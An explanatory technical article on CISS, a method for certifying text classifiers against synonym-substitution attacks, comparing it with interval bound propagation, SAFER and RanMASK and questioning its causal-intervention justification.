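# CISS: certifying text classifiers against word substitutions by smoothing in a latent space

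## Word-substitution attacks and the certified defenses before CISS

CISS (Causal Intervention by Semantic Smoothing) protects text classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories such as favorable and unfavorable reviews, against people who reword a text to get a wrong answer. In *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) turn a text into a vector, add random noise to many copies of the vector, and take the most frequent prediction. They interpret the result as an estimate of a causal effect. For many texts, they can prove that replacing words with substitutes from a fixed list would not change the answer.

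### The attack

A classifier can do well on ordinary text and still misclassify a text when one word is replaced. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained a network in the usual way on IMDB film reviews. The network correctly classified a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but classified it as positive when "found" was replaced with "discovered".

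In a word-substitution attack, a fixed table gives every word a substitution set, which contains the word itself and some near-synonyms. The attacker may replace any number of words in a text, each with any member of its set. Jia and colleagues took up to eight neighbors per word from a collection of word vectors in which antonyms lie far apart. When testing, they also excluded replacements that made a sentence much less probable under a language model. Zhao and colleagues drop that filter, so their attacker has more replacements to choose from.

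The attacker may not insert, delete or reorder words. This restriction matters because a single inserted word voids any guarantee of this kind, as Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED*. Researchers still work with the substitution threat. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) define it in almost the same terms in *S-GBT*, though they concede that defenders often cannot know which synonyms the attacker uses.

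There are usually too many allowed texts to check them all. Ten words with five options each already give 5^10 = 9,765,625 texts. For IMDB reviews, Jia and colleagues report a median of 10^31 allowed texts per review and a maximum of 10^271. At a billion texts per second, checking all the texts for the median review would take about 300 trillion years.

Treating all synonyms as one word doesn't work either, because synonyms have synonyms of their own. When Jia and colleagues grouped words connected by chains of synonyms, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary ended up in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

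### Certified and empirical accuracy

One way to measure a defense is by its empirical accuracy, the share of test texts that the classifier still labels correctly under a particular attack program. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) ran one such program against BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, and BERT's accuracy on IMDB fell from 91% to 20.1%. The weakness of this measure is that a better attack may lower the accuracy further.

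Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier gets right and for which someone has proved that no allowed text changes the answer. Every attack that keeps to the table must fail on such a text, so the text also counts toward empirical accuracy. Certified accuracy therefore cannot exceed empirical accuracy for the same classifier and table. The share of texts that are truly safe lies between the two.

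Certified accuracy is sometimes close to accuracy under attack. The best classifier of Jia and colleagues had 74.2% certified accuracy and 75.0% accuracy against a genetic algorithm that searched for harmful substitutions. Another classifier, which they trained on randomly substituted texts, had 0.3% certified accuracy and 35.2% accuracy under attack. A gap that wide could mean that the attack was too weak or that the proof was too crude.

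### Interval bound propagation

Jia and colleagues obtained their proofs with interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces the very large set of allowed texts with ranges of numbers. A network reads each word as a vector. For each coordinate, they take the smallest and largest values among the vectors in the word's substitution set. These ranges form a box containing every vector the attacker could supply at that position, along with many that belong to no word. They then pass the boxes through the network layer by layer, computing lower and upper bounds on each unit's value. If the correct label still scores highest in the worst case, no allowed text can change the prediction.

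A unit that computes x₁ − x₂ has weights 1 and −1. If x₁ lies within 0.2 of 1.0 and x₂ lies within 0.3 of 0.4, the output lies between 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 and 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1, or within 0.5 of 0.6. In general, the output's half-width is the sum of the inputs' half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, which here gives |1| × 0.2 + |−1| × 0.3 = 0.5.

The IBP bound is exact for one unit but can become loose in the next layer. Suppose a neighboring unit computes x₁ + x₂, also with half-width 0.5, and a later unit adds the two results. The sum is 2x₁, which can move by 0.4 in either direction. IBP gives a half-width of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, because the two intervals contain no information about x₂ canceling out.

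These errors compound from layer to layer. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves that the bounds grow exponentially even in linear networks whose layers only rotate or reflect their input. For example, a rotation by 45 degrees can widen the computed box by a factor of √2, so twenty of them can widen it by a factor of 1,024, though the true range never grows by more than a factor of √2. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) likewise found in experiments on image networks that tightness fell exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width.

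To counter the looseness, Jia and colleagues trained the network to minimize a mix of its ordinary loss and the IBP bound on its worst-case loss. This worked in shallow networks, though accuracy on unaltered reviews dropped from 89% to 81%. Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, whereas the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours. But their LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and so has a long chain of computation, reached only 63.0% certified accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues tried IBP on BERT, the bounds became too loose to use, and they entered "N.A." in their results. Ye and colleagues also point out that the boxes enclose vectors of whole words, which rules out models that read characters or, like BERT, fragments of words.

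### Randomized smoothing for images

Work on images had meanwhile produced a guarantee that doesn't depend on the network's depth, or on anything else inside it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make many copies of an image, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, let an ordinary classifier label them all and take the majority vote. If the top class has probability at least p_A under the noise, and p_A is above one half, the vote provably stays the same for every change to the image of length less than

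R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Length here is Euclidean distance, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 when p_A = 0.9 and 1.16 when p_A = 0.99.

The proof uses the worst classifier consistent with p_A, which for a shift δ divides the space in two along a plane perpendicular to δ. The shift lowers this classifier's probability for the top class to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than R. Since such a classifier could exist, p_A alone is not enough to prove a larger radius.

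Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. The guarantee is therefore statistical, unlike IBP's, which is absolute. Certification is also slow, taking 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs. But they certified 49% of their ImageNet test images at radius 0.5, and no other certified defense had worked on images of that size.

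None of this transfers directly to text. Adding 0.1 to a pixel changes it slightly, but there is no way to add 0.1 to the word "film". As Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) note in *Text-CRS*, words have no numerical relationship from which to measure a distance. Adding the noise to word vectors helps only partly, because the attacker may replace every word. If each word in a 231-word text (the average length of an IMDB review) moves by the same distance, the whole text moves about 15 times that distance, which soon exceeds a fixed certified radius.

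### SAFER: random synonyms

SAFER, a method by Ye and colleagues, keeps the vote but uses random word replacements as the noise. It gives each word two sets. The attacker chooses from the substitution set, and the defender draws random replacements from the perturbation set. To build the perturbation set, SAFER follows chains of synonyms outward from the word and keeps the 100 words most similar to it, or all of them if there are fewer than 100.

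To classify a text, SAFER replaces every word with a random member of its perturbation set, labels the result, and repeats this 5,000 times. The certificate comes from the overlap between perturbation sets. If the sets of "film" and "movie" have 100 words each and share 98, then after an attacker swaps one word for the other, 98% of the random draws for that word could also have come from the original word's set. For each word, SAFER takes the smallest overlap with any of its synonyms, then multiplies these overlaps across the text. An attack can change any label's share of the vote by at most q_X, which is one minus this product. In the worst case, the leading label loses q_X and the runner-up gains q_X, so the prediction is safe if the lead exceeds 2q_X.

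With ten replaceable words and an overlap of 0.98 each, q_X is 0.18, and a lead of 37 percentage points is enough for certification. With an overlap of 0.90 each, q_X is 0.65 and no lead is enough. Without small clusters, long reviews would be practically impossible to certify. All words in a cluster of fewer than 100 words have the same perturbation set, so their overlap is 1 and replacing them does not increase q_X.

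SAFER needs only the classifier's answers, so it works with any model. Applied to BERT it reached 87.35% certified accuracy on IMDB, the first practically useful certificate for a model of that size. With a small convolutional network it reached 81.16%, against 79.74% for the IBP method of Jia and colleagues. (That method had scored 74.2% in its own paper, with a different synonym table and test sample, so such figures compare only within one test.)

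On the small network, cutting the limit on perturbation set size from 100 words to 20 left ordinary accuracy at about 88% but lowered certified accuracy to 65.58%. Raising the limit to 1,000 lowered ordinary accuracy to 67.54%, presumably because the random replacements then had little to do with the original words.

### RanMASK: hidden words

SAFER and IBP both assume the defender has the attacker's synonym table. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, thought this unrealistic because real attack programs may use up to 50 synonyms per word, generate them during the attack, or misspell words. Their method, RanMASK, doesn't need the table. It replaces randomly chosen words with the placeholder used in BERT's training, classifies what remains, and takes a vote over many such copies.

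If all the words that the attacker changed happen to be hidden, the masked copy is identical to one made from the original text, and the classifier's answer is the same. Only copies that show at least one changed word can go wrong. For a text of h words of which k stay visible, with d changed by the attacker, the share of such copies is

Δ = 1 − C(h−d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The label's share of the vote, p, can fall by at most βΔ. Here β is the probability that the classifier picks the label on copies of the original that show at least one of the d positions. If p − βΔ is above one half, the label stands.

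If RanMASK hides 90% of a 40-word news item, four words stay visible, and Δ for five changed words is 0.43. If it hides only half the words, Δ rises to 0.98. RanMASK therefore has to hide most of the text to certify more than a word or two.

The safe value of β is 1, which in the 40-word example requires a vote share above 0.93. Zeng and colleagues use p in place of β, which lowers the requirement to 0.87. They justify this with an experiment in which the two were nearly equal, but they averaged over randomly chosen positions. If an attacker targets the words that reveal the label, β can be larger than p, so a certificate computed this way is an estimate rather than a strict proof.

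With that caveat, RanMASK certified over half of the test texts against changes to any five words on AG News, a collection of short news items sorted by topic. On SST-2, which consists of single sentences from film reviews, it certified over half against changes to any two. According to the journal version by Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), the AG News result needed 90% to 95% of the words to be masked. Accuracy on unaltered texts was 91.1% at 90% masking, compared with 96.2% at 40%. The SST-2 result needed 70% to 80% masking, which lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points. At 90% masking, the SST-2 classifier did no better than chance, because the sentiment of a sentence often depends on one word and that word was usually hidden. When Huang and colleagues reran RanMASK on AG News at 80% masking, the median text was certified against two changed words, whereas Zeng and colleagues had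 found three at that rate.

### The gap that CISS aimed at

RanMASK protects against arbitrary changes to a few words, but it cannot protect against an attacker who may replace every word, because Δ is then 1. For that attacker, the choice in 2022 was between IBP, which does not scale to BERT, and SAFER, which does but needs noise designed around the attack. Zhao and colleagues object that SAFER's noise forces many unrelated words into the same neighborhoods, which makes it harder for the classifier to tell texts apart. Their method, CISS, applies IBP only to a shallow encoder and adds Gaussian noise to the encoder's output. The noise does not have to be designed for each attack, though the defender still needs the substitution table to compute how far an attacker can move the encoded text.

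## How CISS builds its guarantee

CISS splits a classifier into a shallow part and a deep part. Interval bounds on the shallow part limit how far an attacker can move the vector that represents a text. Gaussian smoothing of the deep part makes it possible to prove that the label stays the same within some distance of that vector. If this distance is at least as large as the limit from the interval bounds, no allowed substitution can change the label.

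### From text to label

CISS first uses an encoder s to turn a text x, such as a film review, into a vector s(x). The encoder is a shallow convolutional network, which slides small filters along the text and combines a few neighboring words at a time. CISS then adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the vector. The base classifier f gives each label a probability on each noisy copy, and CISS predicts the label that most often has the highest probability.

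Zhao and colleagues tested a system in which f is BERT-base with a small convolutional decoder in front of it. BERT normally takes language as input, so the decoder converts the noisy latent vector into something BERT can process. They add that a base classifier without language pretraining might not need a decoder.

BERT therefore receives only the shallow encoder's output with noise added, so it cannot recover a distinction that the encoder has lost. The advantage is that the proof doesn't have to account for BERT's layers.

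### Comparing two distances

Theorem 3 of the CISS paper states the guarantee. Let q be the probability that f gives to label y, averaged over the noise, and let q′ be the highest average probability of any other label. If q is the larger of the two, the certified radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(q′)).

With only two labels, q′ is 1 − q and the formula reduces to σΦ⁻¹(q), the same form as for images. Let R̂ be an upper bound on the distance from s(x) to the vector of any allowed text. If R̂ ≤ R, the theorem guarantees that the smoothed classifier gives label y to every allowed text.

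Any allowed substitution leaves the vector within R̂ of s(x), and the smoothed prediction stays the same everywhere within R of s(x). Therefore, if R̂ ≤ R, every allowed text gets the same label as the original.

Nothing in this argument is specific to synonyms. It would hold for any kind of alteration, provided that someone could compute R̂ for it, and computing R̂ is where the substitution table comes in. IBP gives a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ for each coordinate sᵢ of the vector. From these, Zhao and colleagues compute

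R̂ = √( Σᵢ max(uᵢ − sᵢ, sᵢ − lᵢ)² ).

CISS bounds how far an attacker can move the text's vector by the distance from that vector to the farthest corner of the box. This bound is usually too large, partly because the box itself may be too large and partly because possibly no single text reaches that corner, since the substitution that pushes one coordinate to its limit may leave another unchanged. Overestimating the distance can make CISS abstain on a stable text, but it cannot produce a false certificate.

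Take a vector with three coordinates. The first has the value 1.0 and can range from 0.5 to 1.3, so its largest deviation is 0.5. If the largest deviations of the other two are 0.7 and 0.8, then

R̂ = √(0.25 + 0.49 + 0.64) ≈ 1.17.

Let σ be 1, and suppose the winning label provably gets at least 98% of the votes. Then R = Φ⁻¹(0.98) ≈ 2.05, which is more than 1.17, so CISS certifies the text. Even the worst allowed substitution would leave the label with at least Φ(2.05 − 1.17), or about 81%, of the votes. If the proven share is only 80%, R is about 0.84 and CISS abstains, even though there may well be no allowed substitution that changes the label. CISS certifies this text only if the proven share is above about 88%.

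Real vectors have many more coordinates, and small deviations add up. A hundred coordinates that can each move by 0.117 also give an R̂ of 1.17. The encoder therefore has to keep almost every coordinate steady under substitution while keeping texts with different labels apart. By the theorem, the regions that CISS certifies around two texts with different labels cannot overlap, so their vectors must be at least as far apart as the sum of their R̂ values.

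### Counting votes

CISS estimates the vote in the same two steps as image smoothing. It draws 50 noisy vectors to guess the winning label and another 30,000 to compute p_A, a lower bound on that label's true share. The bound is wrong with probability at most α = 0.001. CISS issues a certificate if p_A is above one half and σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is at least R̂, and abstains otherwise.

The separate batch of 50 matters because picking the winner and measuring its share on the same draws would tend to overestimate the share.

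This procedure counts votes, whereas Theorem 3 averages probabilities. Zhao and colleagues prove a second version of the theorem for votes. Counting votes simplifies the statistics because the count follows a binomial distribution. The two versions can give very different radii. If f assigns the right label a probability of 0.6 on every noisy copy, the average is 0.6 and the radius is only 0.25σ. But the label wins every vote, so the radius from the votes is as large as the procedure allows.

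That maximum is about 3.5σ. If the label's true share is p, the chance that all 30,000 draws agree is p^30,000. The lower bound after a unanimous vote is the value of p at which this chance equals 0.001:

p_A = 0.001^(1/30,000) ≈ 0.99977, and Φ⁻¹(0.99977) ≈ 3.5.

With σ = 1, CISS cannot certify a text whose R̂ is above 3.5, however stable the classifier is. Ten times as many draws would raise this limit only to about 4.1σ.

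To test different settings, Zhao and colleagues used a faster procedure with 300 draws and α = 0.05, which has a ceiling of about 2.33σ. On Yelp, a collection of business reviews, it certified 90.47% of the texts, compared with 90.58% for the full procedure. On IMDB it certified 75.25%, compared with 76.45%. Every text it certified must have had an R̂ of at most 2.33, so the trained encoder keeps R̂ well under the full procedure's ceiling for at least three quarters of the IMDB reviews. The faster procedure's certificates are also weaker, because each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

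### Training for the certificate

An ordinary encoder has no reason to map synonyms to nearby points, so the training has to make it do so. CISS minimizes the sum of two terms. The first is the usual cross-entropy loss, which is low when f gives the correct label a high probability, here computed on noisy vectors. The second is a penalty,

γ · max(0, R̂ − R + m),

where m is a safety margin and γ sets the weight of the penalty. Zhao and colleagues use γ = 4 and m = 1. They first train with cross-entropy alone until the network settles, then add the penalty and raise γ gradually.

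In the worked example, the certified text with R̂ = 1.17 and R = 2.05 still has an excess of 0.12 and a penalty of about 0.5, because R does not exceed R̂ by the full margin of 1. With R = 0.84, the penalty is about 5.3. Training can lower the penalty by changing the encoder to shrink R̂ and the base classifier to enlarge R, since both distances depend smoothly enough on the network's weights for gradient descent.

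When γm is at least 1, this loss is an upper bound on the certification error, the share of texts for which R does not exceed R̂. For each such text, R̂ − R is zero or more, so the expression inside the penalty is at least m and the penalty is at least γm, which is at least 1. The penalty for every other text is zero or more, so the average penalty over all texts is at least the certification error. Adding cross-entropy preserves the bound because cross-entropy is never negative. The bound also covers misclassified texts, because R is zero or negative when a wrong label has the highest average probability.

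Zhao and colleagues give a longer proof, adapted from MACER, an earlier training method that enlarges certified radii. The proof uses cross-entropy to cover the misclassified texts. That step needs base-2 logarithms, because with natural logarithms the cross-entropy of a misclassified text can be as low as 0.69. The result still holds because the penalty alone is enough.

The bound assumes the exact R, averaged over all noise, but in practice training estimates R roughly from a single noisy copy of each text. The loss also uses probabilities, whereas the final certificate uses votes. These differences don't invalidate the certificates, because CISS computes them afresh after training, but a poorly trained model would receive fewer of them.

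### How much the settings matter

Zhao and colleagues varied γ and m and measured certified accuracy with the cheaper procedure:

| γ | m | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 73.38% | 48.13% |
| 2 | 1 | 89.72% | 71.20% |
| 4 | −0.5 | 81.70% | 66.40% |
| 4 | 0 | 89.65% | 70.26% |
| 4 | 1 | 90.47% | 75.25% |
| 4 | 2 | 90.33% | 75.20% |
| 8 | 1 | 90.15% | 74.37% |

The penalty clearly has a large effect, since IMDB accuracy is 27 percentage points lower with γ = 0.25 than with γ = 4. Zhao and colleagues take these results as support for the bound, because accuracy is low where γm is well below 1 and levels off where it is large. But accuracy doesn't visibly jump at the threshold. With γ = 4 and m = 0 the bound fails, yet IMDB accuracy is within a percentage point of its value with γ = 2 and m = 1, where the bound holds. The results fit equally well with the simpler explanation that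 training harder for robustness helps up to a point and then makes little further difference.

They chose the settings that scored best in these tests. They appear to have used the same test reviews as for their main results, since the best IMDB score in the table is also the score they report for the final model under the procedure that needs less computation. This probably inflated the result only slightly, as doubling either γ or m from the chosen values lowers the score by less than one point.

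The noise level σ has little effect on certified accuracy. On Yelp, certified accuracy was 90.30% at σ = 0.5, 90.47% at 1, 90.43% at 2 and 90.14% at 4. But in image smoothing, σ needs careful tuning because the size of an attack in pixels is fixed. Too little noise gives a small certified radius, and too much obscures the image.

In CISS, the encoder can set the scale of its own outputs. Suppose that σ doubles, the encoder doubles its outputs, and the base classifier first halves its inputs. The halved noisy vectors are the same as before, so every vote is the same. R doubles with σ, and R̂ doubles with the encoder's outputs, so CISS certifies the same texts. The ratio of R̂ to σ is what matters, and training can adjust it at any value of σ. The trade-off between robustness and accuracy on unaltered texts remains, but γ now controls it. Zhao and colleagues vary γ rather than σ when they plot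 this trade-off.

### What a certificate covers

A CISS certificate covers only the substitutions in the table. In principle, Theorem 3 also allows for misspellings, insertions and deletions, but the encoder bound that Zhao and colleagues compute does not include them. They tested CISS on paraphrased and edited texts, but those results are only empirical.

Even for listed substitutions, α = 0.001 allows for up to 25 false certificates on average over the 25,000 IMDB test reviews.

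Zhang and colleagues object that CISS gives a radius only in its semantic space, so one can't tell from an R of 2.05 how many words an attacker may replace. The radius in their own method, Text-CRS, can be interpreted in terms of word substitutions. In their example, a radius of 200 for a 50-word sentence means that every word can be replaced with any of its four closest synonyms.

The objection matters little for the question CISS was built to answer, because R̂ already accounts for an attacker who replaces every word. A certified text is therefore safe whatever the number of replacements. The objection matters more for texts on which CISS abstains. A defender might want to know whether such a text is at least safe against three substitutions, but the reported radius doesn't show this. Finding out would require computing a new R̂ for attackers limited to three words. The latent units also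 make it meaningless to compare radii between two trained models, since doubling a model's latent scale doubles all its radii.

In the experiments, CISS computes R̂ around the clean review and proves that no allowed rewording changes its label. A deployed filter gets text that someone may already have reworded, without the original. It can run the same procedure on that text, but the certificate covers the original only if the original is an allowed rewording of the text it received. This requires a symmetric table, in which "movie" lists "film" whenever "film" lists "movie". A table of each word's nearest neighbors may not be symmetric, because "movie" can be among the eight words closest to "film" even when eight other words are closer to "movie" than "film" is.

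Even with a symmetric table, CISS may be unable to certify the reworded text when it could certify the original. In the worked example, an attack could lower the vote share from 98% to 81%. If R̂ around the new text is again 1.17, certification requires a share of 88%. CISS would still predict the right label but could not certify it. Certified accuracy on a test set therefore doesn't measure the share of incoming messages that a deployed system could certify.

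The running system also differs slightly from the theorem, which is about the vote over infinitely many draws. When CISS predicts without certifying, it takes a limited number of draws and abstains unless the leading label beats the runner-up by a statistically significant margin. At α = 0.001, even a unanimous vote needs at least 11 draws. In a two-way vote, a label with a true share of 81% needs around 30 draws, but one that an attack has pushed down to 51% needs about 27,000. So if an attack leaves the certified label barely ahead, the system can abstain even though the certificate holds in theory.

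### Cost, and what BERT receives

CISS took about 12 hours, or 1.7 seconds per review, to certify the 25,000 IMDB test reviews on a Tesla V100, a data-center graphics processor from 2017. This is much slower than IBP on a shallow network but much faster than smoothing on ImageNet.

Twelve hours is surprisingly fast for a system built on BERT. At 30,050 draws per review, the whole test set takes about 750 million passes through the base classifier, or some 17,000 per second. BERT-base needs roughly 40 billion arithmetic operations to process a text of 231 words, the average IMDB length. At that rate, the passes would require about 700 trillion operations per second, more than five times the V100's theoretical peak of 125 trillion.

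If the reported time and number of draws are right, BERT cannot have been processing inputs as long as the reviews. Even at peak speed, the chip would have time to process only about 40 positions per pass. Most likely, the encoder compresses the whole review into a vector and the decoder expands that vector into a short sequence. The paper does not give the sequence's length and describes the decoder in only one sentence, so what BERT receives remains unclear. The first author lists the code on GitHub as ConvexCertify, and anyone who wants to reproduce the timing would have to start there.

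The certificates hold whether or not BERT gets a short, noisy summary in place of the review, because the theorem allows any base classifier. But the type of input affects how to interpret the accuracy figures. If BERT does get such a summary, the shallow encoder has to do much of the work of understanding the text, and it is hard to say how much BERT's pretraining on ordinary sentences still contributes. Testing CISS with a smaller network in BERT's place would have settled this, but Zhao and colleagues did not do so.

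## Does the noise estimate a causal effect?

Zhao and colleagues explain the design of CISS in causal terms. They argue that attackers can fool text classifiers because the classifiers learn non-causal correlations, and that averaging over noise removes these correlations.

### The argument and its graph

CISS gives the example of a professional film reviewer who uses more jargon than other people and is harder to please. A classifier trained on such reviews learns to associate jargon with negative labels. This helps on ordinary reviews, but an attacker can exploit it by adding jargon to a favorable one. The reviewer's background is a confounder because it influences both the text and the label.

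The causal graph has four variables: the text X, its content C, the label Y and the confounders N, such as style. The text determines the content, which determines the label (X → C → Y), while N influences both the text and the label (X ← N → Y). The second path, called a backdoor path, makes X and Y correlate even though the text doesn't influence the label through it.

A classifier that fits the observed distribution p(y|x) uses both paths. Zhao and colleagues want one that models p(y|do(x)), the distribution of the label if someone set the text to x regardless of N. Setting the text this way removes the arrow from N to X in the graph.

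The formula for p(y|do(x)) follows in two steps. For observed data, the rules of probability give

p(y|x) = ∫ p(y|x,n) p(n|x) dn.

Deleting the arrow makes N independent of X, so p(n|x) becomes p(n). It doesn't alter how the label depends on the text and the confounder, so p(y|x,n) stays the same. Therefore

p(y|do(x)) = ∫ p(y|x,n) p(n) dn.

This is backdoor adjustment, which Zhao and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The two formulas differ only in how they weight the values of N. The first weights each value by how common it is among people who write texts like x, and the second by how common it is among all reviewers.

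Take a review with favorable content and a lot of jargon. Suppose its label is negative with probability 0.6 if a professional wrote it and 0.2 otherwise, and that professionals write 90% of such texts. The observed probability of a negative label is

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56,

so a classifier that models p(y|x) predicts "negative". If professionals are half of all reviewers, the interventional probability is

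0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40,

and the prediction becomes "positive".

Suppose the same content also exists in plain words, and professionals write only 10% of those texts. The observed probability for the plain version is 0.24. An attacker who replaces the plain words with jargon raises it to 0.56 and changes the prediction. The interventional probability is 0.40 for both versions, so the attack has no effect on a prediction based on it.

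This protection lowers accuracy on unaltered texts. Of the unaltered reviews that contain the jargon, 56% are labeled negative, so the interventional classifier is right about only 44% of them.

### Do attackers exploit a confounder?

Zhao and colleagues never measure N. Their data don't include the author or style of each review, and they don't test whether the substitutions that fool a classifier add jargon or any other sign of a confounder. Replacing "found" with "discovered" changed a network's prediction, perhaps because "discovered" is more common in favorable reviews. But the prediction could also have changed without a confounder, if "discovered" appeared too rarely in similar training sentences for the network to learn how to treat it.

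There is good evidence that text classifiers learn misleading correlations. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020), a simple classifier trained on Amazon Kindle reviews learned to treat "free" as a negative word, because people often mention that a bad book was free. It then made mistakes on favorable reviews containing the word.

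There is also evidence from images that attackers can use such correlations. In *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021) built toy images in which a geometric shape determined the label and blocks of color merely correlated with it. Attacks on an ordinary network mainly altered the color blocks, while attacks on a network trained with their defense had to alter the shape. This supports the causal account where a strong confounder exists, but Tang and colleagues added this confounder deliberately. The experiment doesn't show how much of BERT's weakness to synonyms comes from confounding.

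A correlation can be real and misleading without coming from a confounder. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If only excellent horror films attract that many, horror will correlate with high scores in the data, even if nothing influences both genre and score. The correlation comes from how the films were selected, so averaging over a common cause would not remove it.

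### Does the text cause the label?

Backdoor adjustment estimates the effect of the text on the label. In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) classify review sentiment as a task in which the influence runs the other way, from the reviewer's opinion to the text. They add that manipulating an effect does not change its cause. For example, rewriting a negative film review does not change the reviewer's opinion of the film.

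If they are right, p(y|do(x)) is p(y), whatever the text. Half of the labeled IMDB reviews are positive, so a classifier that modeled the causal effect perfectly would give every review a 50% chance of being positive and do no better than guessing. CISS certifies the correct label for 76.45% of the reviews, so on this view of the data it can't be estimating the causal effect of the text.

One reply is that a label can also come from a reader, whose judgment does depend on the text. Jin and colleagues accept this for the similar task of classifying a writer's intent, where the text causes the label if other people annotate the intent. *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction for sentiment. Zhao and colleagues can also cite their definition of an attack, which requires the altered text to keep its label "from a human's perspective".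 If Y means what a human reader would conclude, then setting the text can change Y.

But the labels in their experiments came from the reviews' writers. According to the IMDB dataset's description on Hugging Face, a review counts as negative if its writer gave the film at most 4 out of 10 and positive if the writer gave it at least 7. *Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Autoencoders for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2020) explains that the Yelp labels also come from ratings, with anything above three stars counting as positive.

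Using readers' labels would also create a new problem for the causal argument. A reader who sees only the text doesn't know whether a professional wrote it, so the writer's background can affect the label only through the text. There is then no arrow from N to Y and no confounding to remove. With writers' labels, the arrow from N to Y is plausible because professionals may be stricter, but the arrow from text to label is in doubt.

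Both arrows can hold if reviewers work out their opinions as they write and choose a score afterward. In *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate how often this happens. They scored the sentiment of each sentence in a review and compared the star rating with two averages. If the rating was closer to the average of all the sentences, they inferred that the reviewer had weighed the evidence first, so the text caused the rating. If it was closer to the average of the most extreme sentence and the last one, they inferred that the opinion came first. The second rule comes from psychological research in which people judged past experiences mainly by their peak and their end.

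By this measure, the text caused the rating in 56% of 34,851 Yelp reviews, 54% of the Amazon reviews and 39% of the app reviews. The measure is indirect, since someone can form a balanced opinion before writing, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the causal direction is hard to recover from existing datasets. Still, the results give no reason to assume that the same causal graph applies to every review.

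A defender can reasonably want stable predictions whether or not the text causes the label. When an attacker rewords a finished review, the reviewer's opinion stays the same, so the prediction should too. Veitch and colleagues formalize a similar goal as counterfactual invariance, which requires that changing an irrelevant variable Z, with all else equal, would not change the classifier's prediction, even if it changed the text.

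The causal direction between text and label still matters for training such a classifier. Veitch and colleagues use star ratings of film reviews as their example of labels that cause the text. They prove that in this case an invariant classifier's predictions must be independent of Z among reviews with the same label. If the text causes the label, and Z and the label are confounded, the predictions must be independent of Z across all reviews.

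If Z is the reviewer's profession, the first condition allows the classifier to give professionals more negative predictions overall, since they write more negative reviews, but the second does not. The two conditions are generally incompatible, so training for the wrong one can discard useful information or fail to produce invariance. Training for either also requires data on Z or a proxy for it, and CISS has neither.

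### Can Gaussian noise replace the confounder?

The backdoor formula can be used only if the confounder is observed. In the jargon example, someone must know which reviewers are professionals to learn the 0.6 and the 0.2. Zhao and colleagues instead assume that p(n) is Gaussian and use the base classifier f(s(x) + n) as p(y|x,n). The average over the noise then has the same form as backdoor adjustment.

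Tang and colleagues had objected to this step a year earlier, and one of them, Hanwang Zhang, also co-wrote the CISS paper. They pointed out that when a defense adds noise to imitate an attack, as randomized smoothing does, nobody can guarantee that the noise equals the real confounder. At best, they wrote, such a defense would resist some of the possible confounders.

Their own method, CiiV, uses an instrumental variable, a variable that is independent of the confounder and affects the outcome only through the input. Suppose that X = C + R and Y = 2X + 3C, where C is now an unobserved confounder and R is an instrument with the same variance. The true effect of X on Y is 2, but an ordinary regression of Y on X gives 3.5 because X is correlated with C. Raising R by one raises X by one and Y by two on average, so we can recover the true effect by comparing outcomes at different values of R,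 without observing C.

For images, Tang and colleagues use masks that imitate the uneven sampling of the human retina and choose the mask centers independently of the image. CiiV also relies on assumptions, in particular that causal features grow in proportion to how much of the image a mask covers while confounding patterns do not. But it doesn't require the noise to have the confounder's distribution.

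The noise in CISS has a more basic problem than a possibly wrong distribution. CISS draws it independently of both the text and the label, whereas a confounder influences both. Independent noise carries no information about the label, so p(y|x,n) = p(y|x), and the adjustment gives

∫ p(y|x,n) p(n) dn = p(y|x) ∫ p(n) dn = p(y|x).

Adjusting for this noise gives back the observed distribution, which the method was supposed to replace. In the jargon example, it amounts to tossing a coin for each review instead of finding out who wrote it. Among the reviews with jargon, 56% are negative whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the average is still 56%.

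The base classifier in CISS also receives only the sum of the text's vector and the noise, s(x) + n, which many texts could have produced. When it is trained with cross-entropy, its best prediction is the average of those texts' labels, weighted by each text's probability given the sum. The smoothed prediction is therefore an average of p(y|x) over texts with nearby vectors.

Zhao and colleagues could reply that the noise doesn't have to match a real confounder, because training adapts the encoder until the noise covers any change an attacker can make. The blurring can then produce the right answer. Suppose the encoder gives the jargon version and the plain version nearly the same vector, and the two are equally common. The prediction for both is the average of 0.56 and 0.24, which equals the interventional probability of 0.40.

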